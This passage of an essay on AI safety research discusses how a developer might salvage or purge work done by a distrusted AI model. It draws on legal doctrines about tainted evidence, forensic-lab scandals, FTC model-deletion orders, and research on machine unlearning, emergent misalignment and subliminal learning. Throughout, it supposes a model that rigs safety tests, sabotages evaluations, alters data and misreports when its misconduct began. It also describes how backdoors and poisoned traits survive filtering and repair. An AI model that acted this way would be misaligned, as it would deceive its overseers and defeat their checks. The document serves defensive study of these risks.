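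The Court excluded what Toy had said in his bedroom. It also barred prosecutors from using Yee's heroin against Toy, because his words had led the agents to it. But it allowed Wong Sun's later confession. Landynski's *Wong Sun v. United States* explains that Wong Sun had been free for several days and came back voluntarily to make it. He would probably not have confessed if the agents hadn't arrested him, but the Court did not think this was enough to exclude the confession. It asked whether the police had obtained the evidence by exploiting the illegal act or by some sufficiently separate means.

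### Three ways to save the evidence

Suppose a distrusted model invented a test for deception in other models. The test uses pairs of nearly identical tasks, only one of which contains signs that somebody is watching. A model scores badly if it behaves worse on the task without those signs. The developer used the test to approve a successor and now has to decide whether to keep the test.

The exception Holmes mentioned is called *independent source*. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), agents forced their way into a Boston warehouse without a warrant and saw bales wrapped in burlap. They left the bales in place, applied for a warrant without mentioning the break-in, and returned with it to seize 270 bales of marijuana. The Supreme Court said prosecutors could use the bales if the second search was independent of the first. It would not be independent if what the agents saw had prompted them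 to seek the warrant or influenced the magistrate who issued it. No court had yet found that the agents would have applied for the warrant without first seeing the bales, so the justices sent the case back.

The developer could keep the paired test on this ground only if a second team had arrived at it without the model. Dated notes could show how the team got the idea, and access logs could show that none of its members had opened the model's write-up. Under *Murray*, the team's reason for starting to look also matters. If a manager who had seen the model's results suggested trying paired tasks, the model's work prompted the search even if the manager passed on no details. If the people who approved the second version accepted it because its scores matched the model's, they were still relying on the model.

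*Inevitable discovery* applies when the police would have found the evidence lawfully anyway. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), Iowa police violated a murder suspect's right to a lawyer by drawing him into conversation on a long drive, and he led them to the body of a ten-year-old girl. About 200 volunteers had been searching for her, and the police stopped the search only when he agreed to help. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the evidence because it was more likely than not that the searchers would have found the body soon afterwards. It wanted courts to base such findings on facts they could verify, such as where the volunteers had been and where they were going next.

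For the paired test, the equivalent of the search party would be a project already under way. A research plan written before the model contributed would help show this, particularly if it assigned staff and computing time and listed paired tasks as the next step, but a researcher's feeling that "we would have thought of that" would not. Even a good plan would save only part of the work. The suspect led police to the same body that the volunteers would have found, whereas the model's version of a test may differ from the one the team would have written, and the flaw may lie in that difference. The exception therefore supports keeping the idea of paired tasks but having someone else write the prompts and scoring code.

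*Attenuation* means that the connection between the evidence and the illegal act has become too weak to justify throwing the evidence out. Chicago detectives arrested Richard Brown without a warrant or good grounds, read him his rights and obtained two incriminating statements. In *Brown v. Illinois* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that reading him his rights was not enough by itself to break the connection. Judges also had to weigh how much time had passed, what had happened in between, and how deliberate and serious the misconduct was.

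The same factors led to the opposite result in *Utah v. Strieff* (2016). An officer unlawfully stopped a man leaving a suspected drug house, looked up his name, and found an outstanding warrant for a traffic offence. He arrested the man on the warrant and found methamphetamine. Only minutes had passed since the stop, but the Court allowed the evidence by five votes to three, mainly because the warrant was valid, older than the stop and unconnected with it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the officer had stopped the man partly to check for warrants, so finding one was connected with the stop.

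The passage of time doesn't fix a faulty test, but a later event can help if, like the warrant, it is independent of the original source. Suppose that, before the distrusted model joined the project, researchers had trained a set of models with known faults, and the paired test later picked out the faulty ones. This would be good evidence that the test works, but much weaker evidence if the distrusted model had suggested that check, for roughly Sotomayor's reason. The seriousness of the misconduct also matters, because a model that sabotaged other tests is more likely to have hidden a flaw in this one than a model that made honest mistakes.

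### Who has to prove it

The outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof, and the strictest rule comes from the law on self-incrimination. The Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves, but the government can still compel a witness to testify if it promises not to use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against that witness. The U.S. Supreme Court approved this in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), but held that if the government later prosecutes the witness over the same matters, it must prove that its evidence comes from a source "wholly independent of the compelled testimony".

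The witness only has to show that he testified under immunity. Prosecutors then have to show where each item of their evidence came from, and can't win by arguing that nobody has found a link between it and the testimony.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Kastigar v. United States*, agreed that a total ban on using the testimony would protect the witness, but doubted that any ban would be total in practice. Information moves through a large agency by long, obscure routes, so even an honest prosecutor can't be sure that no colleague has used the testimony. Marshall thought abuse would be hard to expose because only the government has the records that might show it.

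An AI company would have difficulty tracing an idea to the untrustworthy AI if an engineer sincerely believes the idea was her own. Requiring those who want to keep the work to prove that it is untainted means that a missing record counts against it. If the doubters had to prove the taint instead, the worst-documented contributions would be the easiest to keep.

Evidence that seems independent of a tainted source may still have been obtained with that source's help. In the Second Circuit case *United States v. Kurzer* (1976), the government said that its indictment came from another witness, Steinman, and concerned a transaction that Kurzer had not testified about. That did not explain how prosecutors had obtained Steinman's cooperation. If Kurzer's testimony had helped them get it, Steinman was not an independent source. Similarly, a human-written test might not be fully independent of a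 distrusted model if the model's analysis had persuaded the developer to commission that test instead of another.

Having a second expert interpret the first one's results doesn't help much. *Manslaughter Verdict Vacated Over DNA Analysts' Testimony* (Manganis, 2026) reports that a Massachusetts appeals court overturned a conviction because the DNA analysts who testified had relied on a colleague's laboratory work. Such rulings generally rest on the defendant's right to question whoever did the work, but there is a similar scientific problem, because an analyst who reads a colleague's results hasn't repeated the test. The same is true of an AI that reads a distrusted model's logs.

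### The witnesses who had watched television

In July 1987 Oliver North, a former White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity about secret arms sales to Iran and the use of the profits to support rebels in Nicaragua. Television networks broadcast his testimony live. The prosecutors avoided watching it and sealed the evidence they had already collected. In 1989 a jury convicted North of three offences.

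The prosecutors had shielded themselves from North's testimony, but many of their witnesses had seen or read it, and some had studied it to prepare their own. In *United States v. North* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that this exposure could taint the witnesses' evidence even if no prosecutor had encouraged it. A witness might honestly think he was remembering a meeting in 1985 when he was partly remembering North's description of it. The court set the convictions aside and told the trial judge to examine the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line.

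It also explained that prosecutors could meet their burden by showing that a witness had never been exposed to North's testimony, or that everything the witness said at trial was already on record before the exposure. At the new hearing, a key witness, former national security adviser Robert McFarlane, said that North's testimony had affected his own. The prosecutor dropped the case in September 1991.

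Researchers who have worked with a distrusted model are in much the same position as those witnesses, although how strongly exposure affects people's thinking is a separate question. At a company whose staff use the model every day, everyone may have been exposed, which leaves only the records people made before seeing the model's work. A reviewer can write down her own judgement of an experiment before reading the model's, and file it somewhere she can't edit later. This takes a few minutes, but it can't be done after the model has been discredited.

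### Twenty thousand convictions

A hearing like North's is impractical when one person's work was used in tens of thousands of cases. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at the Hinton state drug laboratory in Boston, was the primary or confirming chemist in about 40,000 cases. She admitted that for two or three years she had sorted samples by appearance, tested only a few, and reported results for all of them. At least a few times, she had turned a negative sample into a positive one.

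Dookhan said she might not be able to tell which samples she had tested properly. The state's highest court therefore decided in 2014 that judges must presume serious misconduct in any case where she had signed the drug certificate. Defendants who had pleaded guilty still had to show a reasonable chance that they would have gone to trial if they had known about her misconduct. The presumption did not cover people who had pleaded guilty before she signed, because her certificate couldn't have influenced their decision.

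By 2016 prosecutors had listed more than 20,000 people whose convictions might be affected. They sent nearly 21,000 letters telling people they could challenge their convictions. The envelopes looked like junk mail, the letters did not mention the right to a free lawyer, and the Spanish version translated "vacated" with a word for moving out of a building. Defendants filed 20 motions in response. A developer that emails everyone who used a distrusted model's work and leaves them to request a review shouldn't expect a much better response.

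In *Kevin Bridgeman & others vs. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), defence lawyers asked the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court to throw out all the convictions at once. The court refused. It reasoned that wholesale dismissal would assume Dookhan's misconduct had made a difference in every case, and that prosecutors could often still hold a fair trial by retesting the drugs. No prosecutor had taken part in the misconduct, so the court saw no need for a stronger deterrent. Permanent dismissal would also be unfair to people who had already won new trials and been convicted again, while dismissal that allowed new charges might expose people to a retrial they had never asked for.

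But the court also changed the procedure so that prosecutors had to act first. Within 90 days, they had to review every case on their lists and file three letters. The first listed people outside the presumption, the second listed convictions that prosecutors would drop for good, and the third listed convictions they wanted to keep. For each conviction in the third letter, they had to certify that they could prove what the drug was without Dookhan's work, using a retest, a positive field test, or an admission the defendant had made before Dookhan signed the drug certificate.

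*Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017) reports that the court dismissed 21,587 cases in April 2017, nearly nine in ten of those on the prosecutors' lists. Prosecutors may still have had independent evidence in some of them. Most of the convictions appear to have been for possession alone, and almost everyone had already served the sentence, so many weren't worth the effort of defending. Becker (2021), in *Mass. High Court Justice Dismisses More 'Dookhan Cases'*, reports that a judge also dismissed more than 100 third-letter cases that prosecutors had once said they could prove, because retrying them would waste public money.

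Retesting works only if the sample is intact. A brief from NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, raised the possibility that Dookhan had corrupted the drugs as well as the paperwork. If she had added cocaine to a negative sample, a properly conducted retest would confirm her false result. Rerunning a distrusted model's analysis has the same weakness if the model could have altered the raw data.

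This problem was much worse at the state's laboratory in Amherst, where the chemist Sonja Farak stole drugs and was under the influence at work for years. She replaced what she took with substances such as soap, candle wax and baking soda, changed weights in the computer system, and stole from samples assigned to other chemists. In 2018 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ordered the wholesale dismissal it had refused in Dookhan's case, but set limits on it. It dismissed three groups of convictions:

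- all those in which Farak had signed the certificate, which prosecutors had already agreed to drop;
- all methamphetamine convictions based on tests at the laboratory during her time there, whoever did the testing, because from her first months she had been drinking the laboratory's methamphetamine *standard*, the reference sample that chemists test against;
- all convictions based on any drug tested there from January 2009, when the court thought her thefts had spread to police samples, until the laboratory closed in January 2013.

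The other chemists' work on other drugs before 2009 was not thrown out, because nothing suggested that she had affected it. An AI developer could limit what it throws out in a similar way. If a distrusted model altered a shared benchmark, every result measured against it is suspect, even those from people who never used the model. In other cases, the dates on which the model gained access to a system may be enough to set the limits.

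Farak told a grand jury that she began taking her colleagues' samples only in the summer of 2012, and the state's Attorney General wanted to use that as the starting date. The court rejected that date because other parts of Farak's account had proved unreliable, and investigators couldn't match the samples she described to the laboratory's records. A model's own account of when its misconduct began deserves similar caution.

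The court was also responding to two state prosecutors who had withheld evidence about how long Farak had been using drugs. Marx (2019), in *CPCS v. AG*, points out that successive official inquiries had understated the damage. Marx represented the people who brought the case, but the court's account largely supports his claim. According to the Associated Press (2018), more than 11,000 convictions had already been thrown out before this ruling, which added thousands more.

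### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has applied a rule of this kind to AI, ordering companies to delete both wrongly collected data and the models built from it. Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The FTC told it to delete any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part," from that data.

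The FTC's best-known order came in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The company had 90 days to destroy its "Affected Work Product", meaning any model or algorithm it had developed even partly with the wrongly obtained data. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the reasoning was that a model is a product of its training data, so deleting only the photos would have let the company keep what it had gained from them. The FTC imposed similar orders on the maker of a weight-loss app for children in 2022 and on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023.

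To comply, a company has to know which models used which data. "In whole or in part" sets no minimum, so a model trained on a million photos must be destroyed even if only a handful were improperly obtained. This applies however well the model works, and even if those photos did not change its behaviour. It is less clear what happens to a second model trained only on the first one's answers. An order to destroy the model avoids the separate technical problem of removing the data's effect while keeping the model.

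The FTC now seems less willing to order companies to delete data and algorithms. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing company, partly because the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador calling such deletion one of "the more extreme measures".

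A 2026 case against the dating service OkCupid fits this trend. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had violated its privacy policy in 2014 by giving an AI company nearly three million users' photos. Mondaq's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return To Section 5 Deception Complaints* describes a settlement that focuses on honest disclosure in future. The FTC brought the case against OkCupid and a related company, not the AI company that received the photos.

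### What a research group should borrow

Courts exclude illegally obtained evidence mainly to discourage police from breaking the law, not to find the truth. Johnny Yee's heroin and the bales in the warehouse were real, and courts accept that excluding such evidence will let some guilty people go free. The FTC's orders similarly stop companies from profiting from their misconduct, whether or not the models work well.

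The Amherst dismissals probably discarded many correct results. According to the Innocence Project's *Massachusetts Court Dismisses Drug Convictions in Cases Tainted by Lab Analyst*, the laboratory reported finding no illegal drug in just 302 of 5,517 samples in its final year, or about 5.5%. That count is unreliable because the discredited analyst worked there, but it suggests that most samples contained what the police thought they did. Discarding an accurate safety test would not deter the model that wrote it and would deprive the developer of a useful tool.

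Judges also have to choose between letting a jury see the evidence and keeping it out. Researchers can give it less weight. Suppose an honest version of the paired test passes 95% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones. A pass is then 19 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. Now suppose there is a chance *q* that the distrusted model rigged the test to pass everything. The ratio becomes

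(*q* + 0.95(1 − *q*)) / (*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*)).

With a 10% chance of rigging, it falls from 19 to about 6.6, and with a 50% chance it falls to about 1.9, which is close to worthless. A *failed* test loses nothing, because a test rigged in this way never fails anyone. A failure is still 19 times as likely from a dangerous model. The developer could therefore go on using the test to look for problems while refusing to approve a release on the strength of it. (This assumes that any rigging favoured the successor. A saboteur might instead want a sound model to fail.)

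*Wong Sun* produced a similar split for a different reason. Prosecutors couldn't use Yee's heroin against Toy, but they could use it against Wong Sun, because the agents had not violated Wong Sun's rights in obtaining it. That reason doesn't apply to research, where the correctness of a result doesn't depend on whose rights were violated.

The three exceptions are still useful because each identifies a way a result can have support that doesn't come from the distrusted source, but they need some adjustment. What prompted the second search matters less in research than in *Murray*, provided that people can check the result for themselves. A search prompted by the distrusted model does more harm when the model can steer people towards tests it predicts its successor will pass.

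The burden of proof carries over with little change, and the third letter from *Bridgeman* is a practical way to apply it. For each contribution a team wants to keep, someone who doesn't depend on it would sign a statement naming the independent support, such as a rerun on data the model couldn't alter or notes from before the model was involved. After 90 days, the developer would stop using anything without a signed statement, except monitoring code and other protections, which would stay in use until it had replacements.

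## Can a distrusted AI's contribution be removed from a successor model?

A team can stop using a distrusted model's test or script at any time, but deleting a training example doesn't remove its effect on a successor that has already learned from it. The FTC avoided this problem by ordering companies to destroy the whole model, and OpenAI avoided it by shutting down its research model's derivatives. A developer that wants to keep the successor has to remove the example's influence from the weights, which can't be done by simple subtraction.

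*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) explains why it is hard to isolate one training example's effect on a model. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced. A bad example at step 1,000 slightly alters what the model learns from every good example after it. The examples also arrive in random order, so two runs on identical data give different weights. Comparing the successor with a second model trained without the bad example would therefore not show that example's effect alone.

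### Going back to before it entered

The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the contribution, since the new model can't learn from something its training didn't include. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint takes less compute and gives the same assurance, provided the checkpoint predates the contribution.

Suppose that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, takes 100 units of compute, and the later training that shapes its behaviour takes 30. The stage at which the distrusted model's work entered determines how much of this training must be redone to remove it.

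| Tainted item | Where to restart | Training to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal used in later training | End of pretraining | 30 |
| Filter for the last 40% of the pretraining text | Checkpoint at 60 units | 70 |
| Filter for all the pretraining text | The beginning | 130 |

In the last two rows, the developer has to repeat the later training even if that training used only human data, because it modified weights that the developer is now discarding. If the successor also wrote data for the later training of another model, that model needs another 30 units.

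These figures don't include the work of remaking the inputs. A new reward signal might take thousands of human judgements. Retraining with the old filter would put the fault back. A new filter has to run over the original text, including everything the old one rejected, so the developer must have kept that text.

Not knowing exactly when the contribution entered also makes retraining more expensive. If investigators know only that it entered between 60 and 90 units into pretraining, they have to restart at 60, which takes 30 more units of pretraining than restarting at 90.

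*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes such a rollback. In its "slowdown" ending, a fictional company discovers that its most advanced AI has been working against it, shuts it down and returns to an older model. The story isn't evidence that a rollback would work. A real company would also have to clean up the code and monitoring systems that the newer model had worked on.

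### Making deletion cheaper in advance

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a way of training that reduces the amount of retraining. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated.

1. Split the training data at random into equal *shards*, with each example in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and pass no information between these models.
3. Introduce each shard's data in stages, or *slices*, and save the model's weights before each new slice.
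4. To get an answer, put the question to all the models and take a majority vote.
5. To delete an example, find its shard and slice, restore the weights saved just before that slice, and retrain that one model from there without the example.

This is *exact unlearning*, which means the procedure produces the same possible models, with the same probabilities, as if the example had never been in the data. With *S* shards of *R* slices each, a single deletion can be up to *S*(*R* + 1)/2 times faster than full retraining, or 510 times for 20 shards of 50 slices.

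Bourtoule and colleagues measured much smaller savings with those settings because they made several deletions. Making eight deletions from a dataset of shoppers' purchases was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and making 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs was 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

On ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, 39 deletions were only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by about 19 points because each model had seen too little data. Starting all the models from one pretrained network cut the drop to about two points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover anything the pretrained network had already learned. A frontier language model split into 20 isolated parts would probably lose even more accuracy.

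A distrusted model's examples would usually also be scattered through the data. If 200 of them were spread at random over 20 shards, the chance that any shard contained none of them would be less than 0.1%, so the developer would have to retrain all 20. It could avoid this by putting everything one AI produced into the same shard from the start.

According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee also requires that the choice of what to delete not depend on the model's outputs. Investigators could easily break this condition, because someone who notices odd behaviour and traces it to particular examples is using the model's outputs to choose what to delete. A modified version of the method that draws each shard independently of the others restores a guarantee for such cases.

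### What would count as forgetting?

Developers who haven't prepared for deletion can try *approximate unlearning*, which adjusts the weights of the finished model. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the data and *F* the part of it to forget. Since training involves chance, running *A* on *D* without *F* could produce many different models, some more likely than others. An unlearning method *U*, which starts from the finished model, also has a distribution of possible results. The aim is to make the two distributions close. Formally, for every set of models *T*,

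P(*U* gives a model in *T*) ≤ e^ε × P(retraining without *F* gives a model in *T*) + δ,

and the same has to hold with *U* and retraining exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical, which is the exact unlearning that SISA provides. When ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no property of the unlearned model can be more than about 10.5% likelier than it would be after retraining.

Behavioural tests can't establish that a distrusted AI's contribution has been removed from a successor model. For example, no number of English prompts can determine whether the unlearned model lies about its training when asked in Welsh.

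The definition of unlearning also compares distributions of models, but a test examines a single model. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that the same data can produce different weights, and that different data can produce the same weights. The weights alone therefore can't prove that a model has forgotten something. Bourtoule and colleagues instead use the procedure that produced the model as proof.

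A developer worried about sabotage could settle for less than this definition requires. It only needs to remove the harmful effect of the training data, whereas a company protecting someone's privacy might need to hide that the model was ever trained on that data. But it is hard to confirm that the harmful effect is gone if nobody knows exactly what it is.

### When some of the bad data is still in there

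Researchers usually judge other unlearning methods by how close they come to retraining. That standard fails if investigators have found only some of the bad data, because the rest goes back into the retrained model. To measure how much this matters, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024, *Corrective Machine Unlearning*) corrupted the training data of image classifiers in two ways. One planted a hidden trigger that made a model misclassify any picture containing it, and the other swapped many of the labels between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. The researchers then ran each unlearning method with between 10% and 100% of the corrupted examples identified.

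When 1% of the training data carried the trigger, retraining from scratch did not help unless investigators had identified at least 80% of those examples. In one case, about 150 bad images left among 50,000 were enough to keep the trigger working. With swapped labels, by contrast, retraining helped steadily more as investigators found more of them.

One method, selective synaptic dampening, removed the trigger when investigators had identified only 10% of the bad examples. It shrinks the weights that matter far more to the known bad examples than to the rest of the data. But it did not undo the effect of the swapped labels, and it lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points on one dataset and three on another. Goel and colleagues found that a few weights mattered far more than the rest to the trigger, while the confusion caused by the swapped labels seemed to be spread over many weights.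 A general tendency that a successor picked up from a distrusted model, such as being lenient towards deception, may be more like the swapped labels than the trigger, although these experiments covered only image classifiers.

*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) later changed the dampening method, reducing its average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Delta-Influence* (2024) estimates which training examples caused the poisoning, using as little as one test example that the model gets wrong because of it. Retraining without those training examples removed several kinds of poisoning, but an investigator could use this method only after seeing the model misbehave.

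The cheaper methods are unreliable even when investigators have identified every bad example. *MUBox* (2025) tested this situation and found that success varied a great deal with the type of poisoning. In 2024, Pawelczyk and colleagues reported that the practical methods they tried failed to remove poisoning from image classifiers and language models, even with generous computing budgets. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes removal as getting harder as the share of identified bad data falls.

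A developer that suspects one of its own models has an advantage not reflected in these experiments, because it can record which training examples the model wrote, whereas outsiders don't label the web data they poison. If the records are complete, the developer could leave out all of those examples and retrain. Such records may therefore help more than a better unlearning method.

### Faults that return

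The easiest response is to train the model further on good examples without first removing the bad data's effects. This often stops the misbehaviour from appearing in ordinary tests, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that it can persist in contexts that resemble the bad data.

Dubiński and colleagues studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code without warning the user may also start giving malicious advice or praising Nazis. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, such as how to make money quickly. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, 0.41% were misaligned,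 about ten times the rate without that instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in either case.

That is a low rate, and the good training had clearly helped. Mixing good and bad data from the start was much less effective. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned under the coding format. Without the format, GPT-4o's rate stayed below 0.4% in mixtures with up to 90% insecure code.

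The trigger can also be a topic rather than a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, and the fish recipes, which made up 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave normal answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

A distrusted model's data will nearly always be mixed with a lot of good data. Developers should keep the tainted data at least until they have used it to write tests. If the distrusted model mostly produced examples about reviewing code, testers should ask the successor model about honesty and oversight during code reviews as well as in ordinary conversation.

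Dubiński and colleagues also tested *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem appropriate. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so. When they repeated the instruction after training, the model also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. It did so 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers and 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them.

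Later training can weaken a repair even when that training is unrelated to the fault. In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues taught GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to cheat by following wrong hints in multiple-choice questions. The hints then made it miss 70.3% of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Training on correct answers cut this to 6.0%, but after further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, it rose to 11.5%. The same repair lasted better in a smaller model, where the rate rose only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

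He and colleagues got a more durable result by starting the model partway through bad answers and rewarding it for recovering. The rate fell to 1.7%, then rose to 3.8% after the unrelated training. They also tried gradient ascent, a standard unlearning technique that pushes a model away from the bad examples. GPT-OSS-20B still followed 46.1% of the hints afterward. The smaller model almost stopped cheating, but only because it could hardly answer questions with hints at all.

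Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that a little extra training can also bring back knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. They found that distilling the unlearned model into a new one with random starting weights copied its behaviour but not the hidden knowledge. This is promising for a developer that wants to remove dangerous knowledge, but if the worry is about dispositions, the new model could pick those up by imitating the old one.

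### Traits that pass through harmless data

Cloud and colleagues first described *subliminal learning* in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
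3. They train a "student", a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 or so of the remaining responses. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" much more often than it did before.

The effect works for only some animals. Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour could pass between models in the same way.

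A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's liking for cats equals *a*, the numbers it writes depend on *a* + *b*, and both weights start at zero. Training the teacher to like cats raises *a* to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student, which starts from the same zero weights, is then trained to match that output. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises each to 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's liking for cats, though it was trained only on numbers.

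The theorem by Cloud and colleagues generalises this. Teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ_T. For a given prompt, let *J* be a table of how much each part of the output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output changes by about *J*Δ_T. One small training step to bring the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

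Δ_S = η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ_T,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖*J*Δ_T‖².

A squared length is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the change to the teacher affects the teacher's answer to the prompt at all, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, even if the prompt has nothing to do with cats.

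The argument depends on the shared starting point, which gives both models the same table *J* (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026). If their tables differed, the product could be negative, and matching the teacher's numbers might make the student like cats less. The result also covers only small changes. It guarantees the direction of the student's first step but not of the whole training run (*Quantum Subliminal Learning*, 2026). *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) found evidence that the alignment lasts over many steps in small networks that recognise handwritten digits.

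#### How often does it happen?

Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's original weights and learns a small adjustment to them. In their experiments, transfer was strongest for adjustments of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer after training all the weights of three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

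The effect also depended on context. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had no instructions. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) challenges the idea that LoRA is necessary for transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo got transfer while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They also found that teacher and student don't need to share starting weights, training data, size or architecture, although in this kind of experiment the effect was usually much weaker when these differed.

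When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the target animal than any student in the comparison group, and the typical increase among those was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, 19% of students exceeded every student in the comparison group, typically by less than one percentage point.

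Tang and colleagues found a smaller gap between related and unrelated models when they used *on-policy distillation*, a method developers increasingly use. The student writes the text, and the teacher provides the probability it would have given each possible next word. A liking for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and students that shared a base model with their teacher did not consistently acquire it more readily.

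Much remains uncertain. Tang and colleagues mostly studied small models and preferences for animals, and they trained their on-policy students with LoRA. For large models trained in full on ordinary text, the evidence is still mostly against transfer. But Cloud and colleagues reliably found transfer in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that training works. A developer shouldn't assume that a successor has inherited a distrusted model's dispositions, but can't rule it out by reading the data.

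#### Why filtering the content isn't enough

Deleting suspicious examples from a distrusted model's data can leave the model's traits in what remains. If the data consists of lists of numbers, for example, a filter that judges each list by its meaning will approve it. Any trait would lie in which numbers the model tended to choose, and no single list need look unusual.

Owain Evans, who took part in the original study, made a similar point to Qureshi (2026) about a different experiment. His team trained a model on 90 harmless personal facts, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model started calling itself Hitler and expressing his political views, even though a reviewer checking the facts one at a time would have had no reason to reject any of them.

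Scrambling the data may not fully remove the teacher's influence. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced each number with a random one, drawn to match how often the teacher used it, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in another family of models. They also cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between different families of models through filtered ordinary prose.

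It is safer to filter by source and discard everything the distrusted model wrote, however harmless it looks. If the developer still needs such data, people or an unrelated model can write replacements, but a model built on the same base as the distrusted one is a poor choice. Anthropic's August study had a rule against training on AI outputs, which would have made this clean-up unnecessary for the small models involved.

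The same caution applies to distilling an unlearned model to make its forgetting last. The new model would learn from the outputs of a model that might still have the unwanted disposition. Random starting weights should reduce the risk, but results from Tang and colleagues suggest they don't remove it.

### Contributions that leave nothing to unlearn

All these methods need a set of examples to forget, *F*, which the formal definition requires to be part of the data *D*. A distrusted model may instead have influenced the training procedure, *A*, in which case there is no *F* to forget.

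Suppose the distrusted model proposed rewarding a successor whenever a grader rated its answers as candid. The successor wrote all the answers and humans built the grader, so the distrusted model contributed only the idea. Training on that reward may still have taught the successor to sound candid instead of being honest. If the developer deleted every answer but retrained with the same reward, the successor would learn the same thing again.

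The developer has to choose a replacement for the reward and repeat the later training, which takes 30 units in the earlier example. Unlike removing data, where "the model without it" has a clear meaning, removing a choice requires someone to say what the team would have chosen otherwise, and there may be no record of an alternative.

Decisions to leave data out are also hard to undo. Suppose the distrusted model selected 400,000 training conversations from a million that people had written, and rejected most of those in which an AI admitted a mistake. Unlearning can act only on the 400,000 that the successor saw, but the fault is in the omission of the other 600,000, which the developer can restore only if it kept them. Adding them in a final round of training would take little compute, but Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that late additions may change the model's behaviour in ordinary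 conversation more than elsewhere. It would be more reliable to return to the checkpoint from before the successor trained on the selected data, and train on a new selection.

Some methods don't need undoing. A developer can test a reward design by training two small models from the same checkpoint, one with the suspect reward and one with a simpler reward that people designed, and comparing them on human-written tests. If the suspect reward does no harm, the developer has some reason to keep it, though some problems may appear only in large models.

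## What is left of a safety case when the source of its evidence is discredited?

Retraining a successor model can take months, and meanwhile the developer has to decide whether anyone may keep using the current one. It would normally justify that decision with a safety case, which the UK's AI Security Institute says should be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Anthropic adopted the institute's definition for its own sketches of AI safety cases, and thinks a full one could easily be hundreds of pages long. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to older safety-critical industries.

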